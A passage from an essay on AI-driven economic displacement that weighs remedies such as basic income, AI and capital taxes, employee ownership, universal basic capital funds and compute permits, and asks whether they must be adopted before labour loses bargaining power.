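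People who can't vote in the country that has the money fare much worse. The rich countries that report their foreign aid to the OECD gave 0.33% of national income in 2024, a tiny fraction of what they spent on social programmes at home. This is a bad sign for people in countries without AI companies, such as a translator in Nairobi who loses her job to an American model and can't vote for an American basic income. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* warns that AI income can move between countries through licences, cloud contracts and the location of intellectual property, so a poor country might be unable to tax it.

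States have also treated dependent people as a financial cost. Nazi Germany murdered about 250,000 disabled people, and its propaganda presented them as a burden on healthy workers. Modern Germany pays for the care of people with the same disabilities. Their legal rights and the political system explain the difference, not their value to employers. This supports Krier's view that institutions matter and shows how much people would be relying on them.

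### What the remedies depend on

The best-known remedy is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. No country has adopted one permanently, but in trials, recipients have generally worked only slightly less. Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment leaves the gap between rich and poor unchanged, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays the tax that funds it. Inequality matters less for survival, since $35 a day would keep a person alive however rich others were.

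Raising the payment as the economy grows matters more. If output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, a fixed payment that started at 10% of average income would be less than 2% of it after ten years. If rents rose with output, the payment might no longer cover a room. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits.

The choice of tax depends on what stays scarce. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking and anyone can copy it onto any available chip, thinking becomes abundant and hardware limits output. Hardware's share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares going to workers and to AI software fall towards zero. A token tax, which charges for the text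 that AI models process, would help at first but eventually raise very little.

A tax on capital would still work unless owners moved their capital abroad. Land can't be moved, but natural resources currently account for less than 5% of income. Taxes on consumption discourage investment less than taxes on capital do and could be useful during the transition, but they would not cover any resources that AI systems used for their own expansion.

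Politicians have begun to take taxes on AI seriously. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that federal lawmakers, state governments and AI companies are discussing them. OpenAI has revived Sam Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund, which would share out the gains from owning AI capital.

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman prefers worker ownership to taxes and benefits. In IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he imagines a robot that can do the reader's job and earn the reader's pay. A worker who owned the robot would keep the income and gain free time, but if someone else owned it, the worker would have to look for a worse job. Freeman doubts that governments with ageing populations and tight budgets would redistribute enough. He recommends pension funds, profit-sharing and above all employee ownership, as practised by the British retailer John Lewis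 and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain.

Employee ownership is limited because a company without employees has no employee-owners, and it does nothing for the young people whom firms are no longer hiring. Most people would also be starting with almost nothing. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public companies.

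Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake, whether or not they had a job. Milanović's unsellable shares in AI companies are one form. In another, large companies would hand over some of their shares to a public fund, and every citizen would hold an equal claim on its income. Payments would rise automatically with profits. Growiec and colleagues would likewise ban people from selling these claims, so that ownership didn't become concentrated again.

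The fund might not have to be very large. If output grew tenfold and nearly all of it went to capital, a fund that owned about 0.5% of the world's capital and paid out all its income could give everyone $3 a day. To give everyone $35 a day, it would need to own about 6%. Borretti's objection applies here too, since a government could also confiscate citizens' shares. But it would then be taking property from every voter rather than from a few unpopular billionaires.

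Governments could also charge companies for the right to build computing power. Growiec and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal, Plan A, under which countries would cap the production of chips and robots, auction tradable permits to build them and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find this harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because they would have to pay before they could build. The scheme would need countries to agree on the cap and inspect one another's factories, and any country that refused could attract the industry.

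### Whether the remedies have a deadline

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a short statement calling for urgent preparation. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

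Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 people signed the statement within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. They could agree partly because the statement doesn't choose between basic income, shared ownership and other policies. Fortune (2026) noted that it doesn't claim to have answers.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* sets a clearer deadline, arguing that governments must pass AI taxes while they still have an incentive to. This argument is more convincing for some remedies than for others.

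| Remedy | What it depends on | Whether it must come before labour loses its bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | Voters keeping control of the state | No, but any later government could cut it |
| Employee ownership | People having jobs at firms that own the machines | Yes |
| Equal shares in capital | A ban on selling them, and a state that respects them | Not strictly, but owners will be better able to resist later |
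| Permits for chips and robots | International agreement and inspections | Largely, because a permit can't charge for machines that already exist |
| Land tax | Fair valuations | No, because land can't leave the country |

Acting early is risky because nobody yet knows how much of the economy AI will take over. A heavy tax on chips, for example, could slow growth that would have made it cheaper to support people. Broad ownership carries less of this risk, since the dividends people receive will be modest if AI falls short of expectations and large if it replaces them.

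Labour is also unlikely to lose all its bargaining power at once. Office workers could lose the power to strike while electricians and nurses still had it. Even after both groups had lost it, voters could pass a basic income as long as the government depended on human soldiers and police, who might refuse to help it ignore an election.
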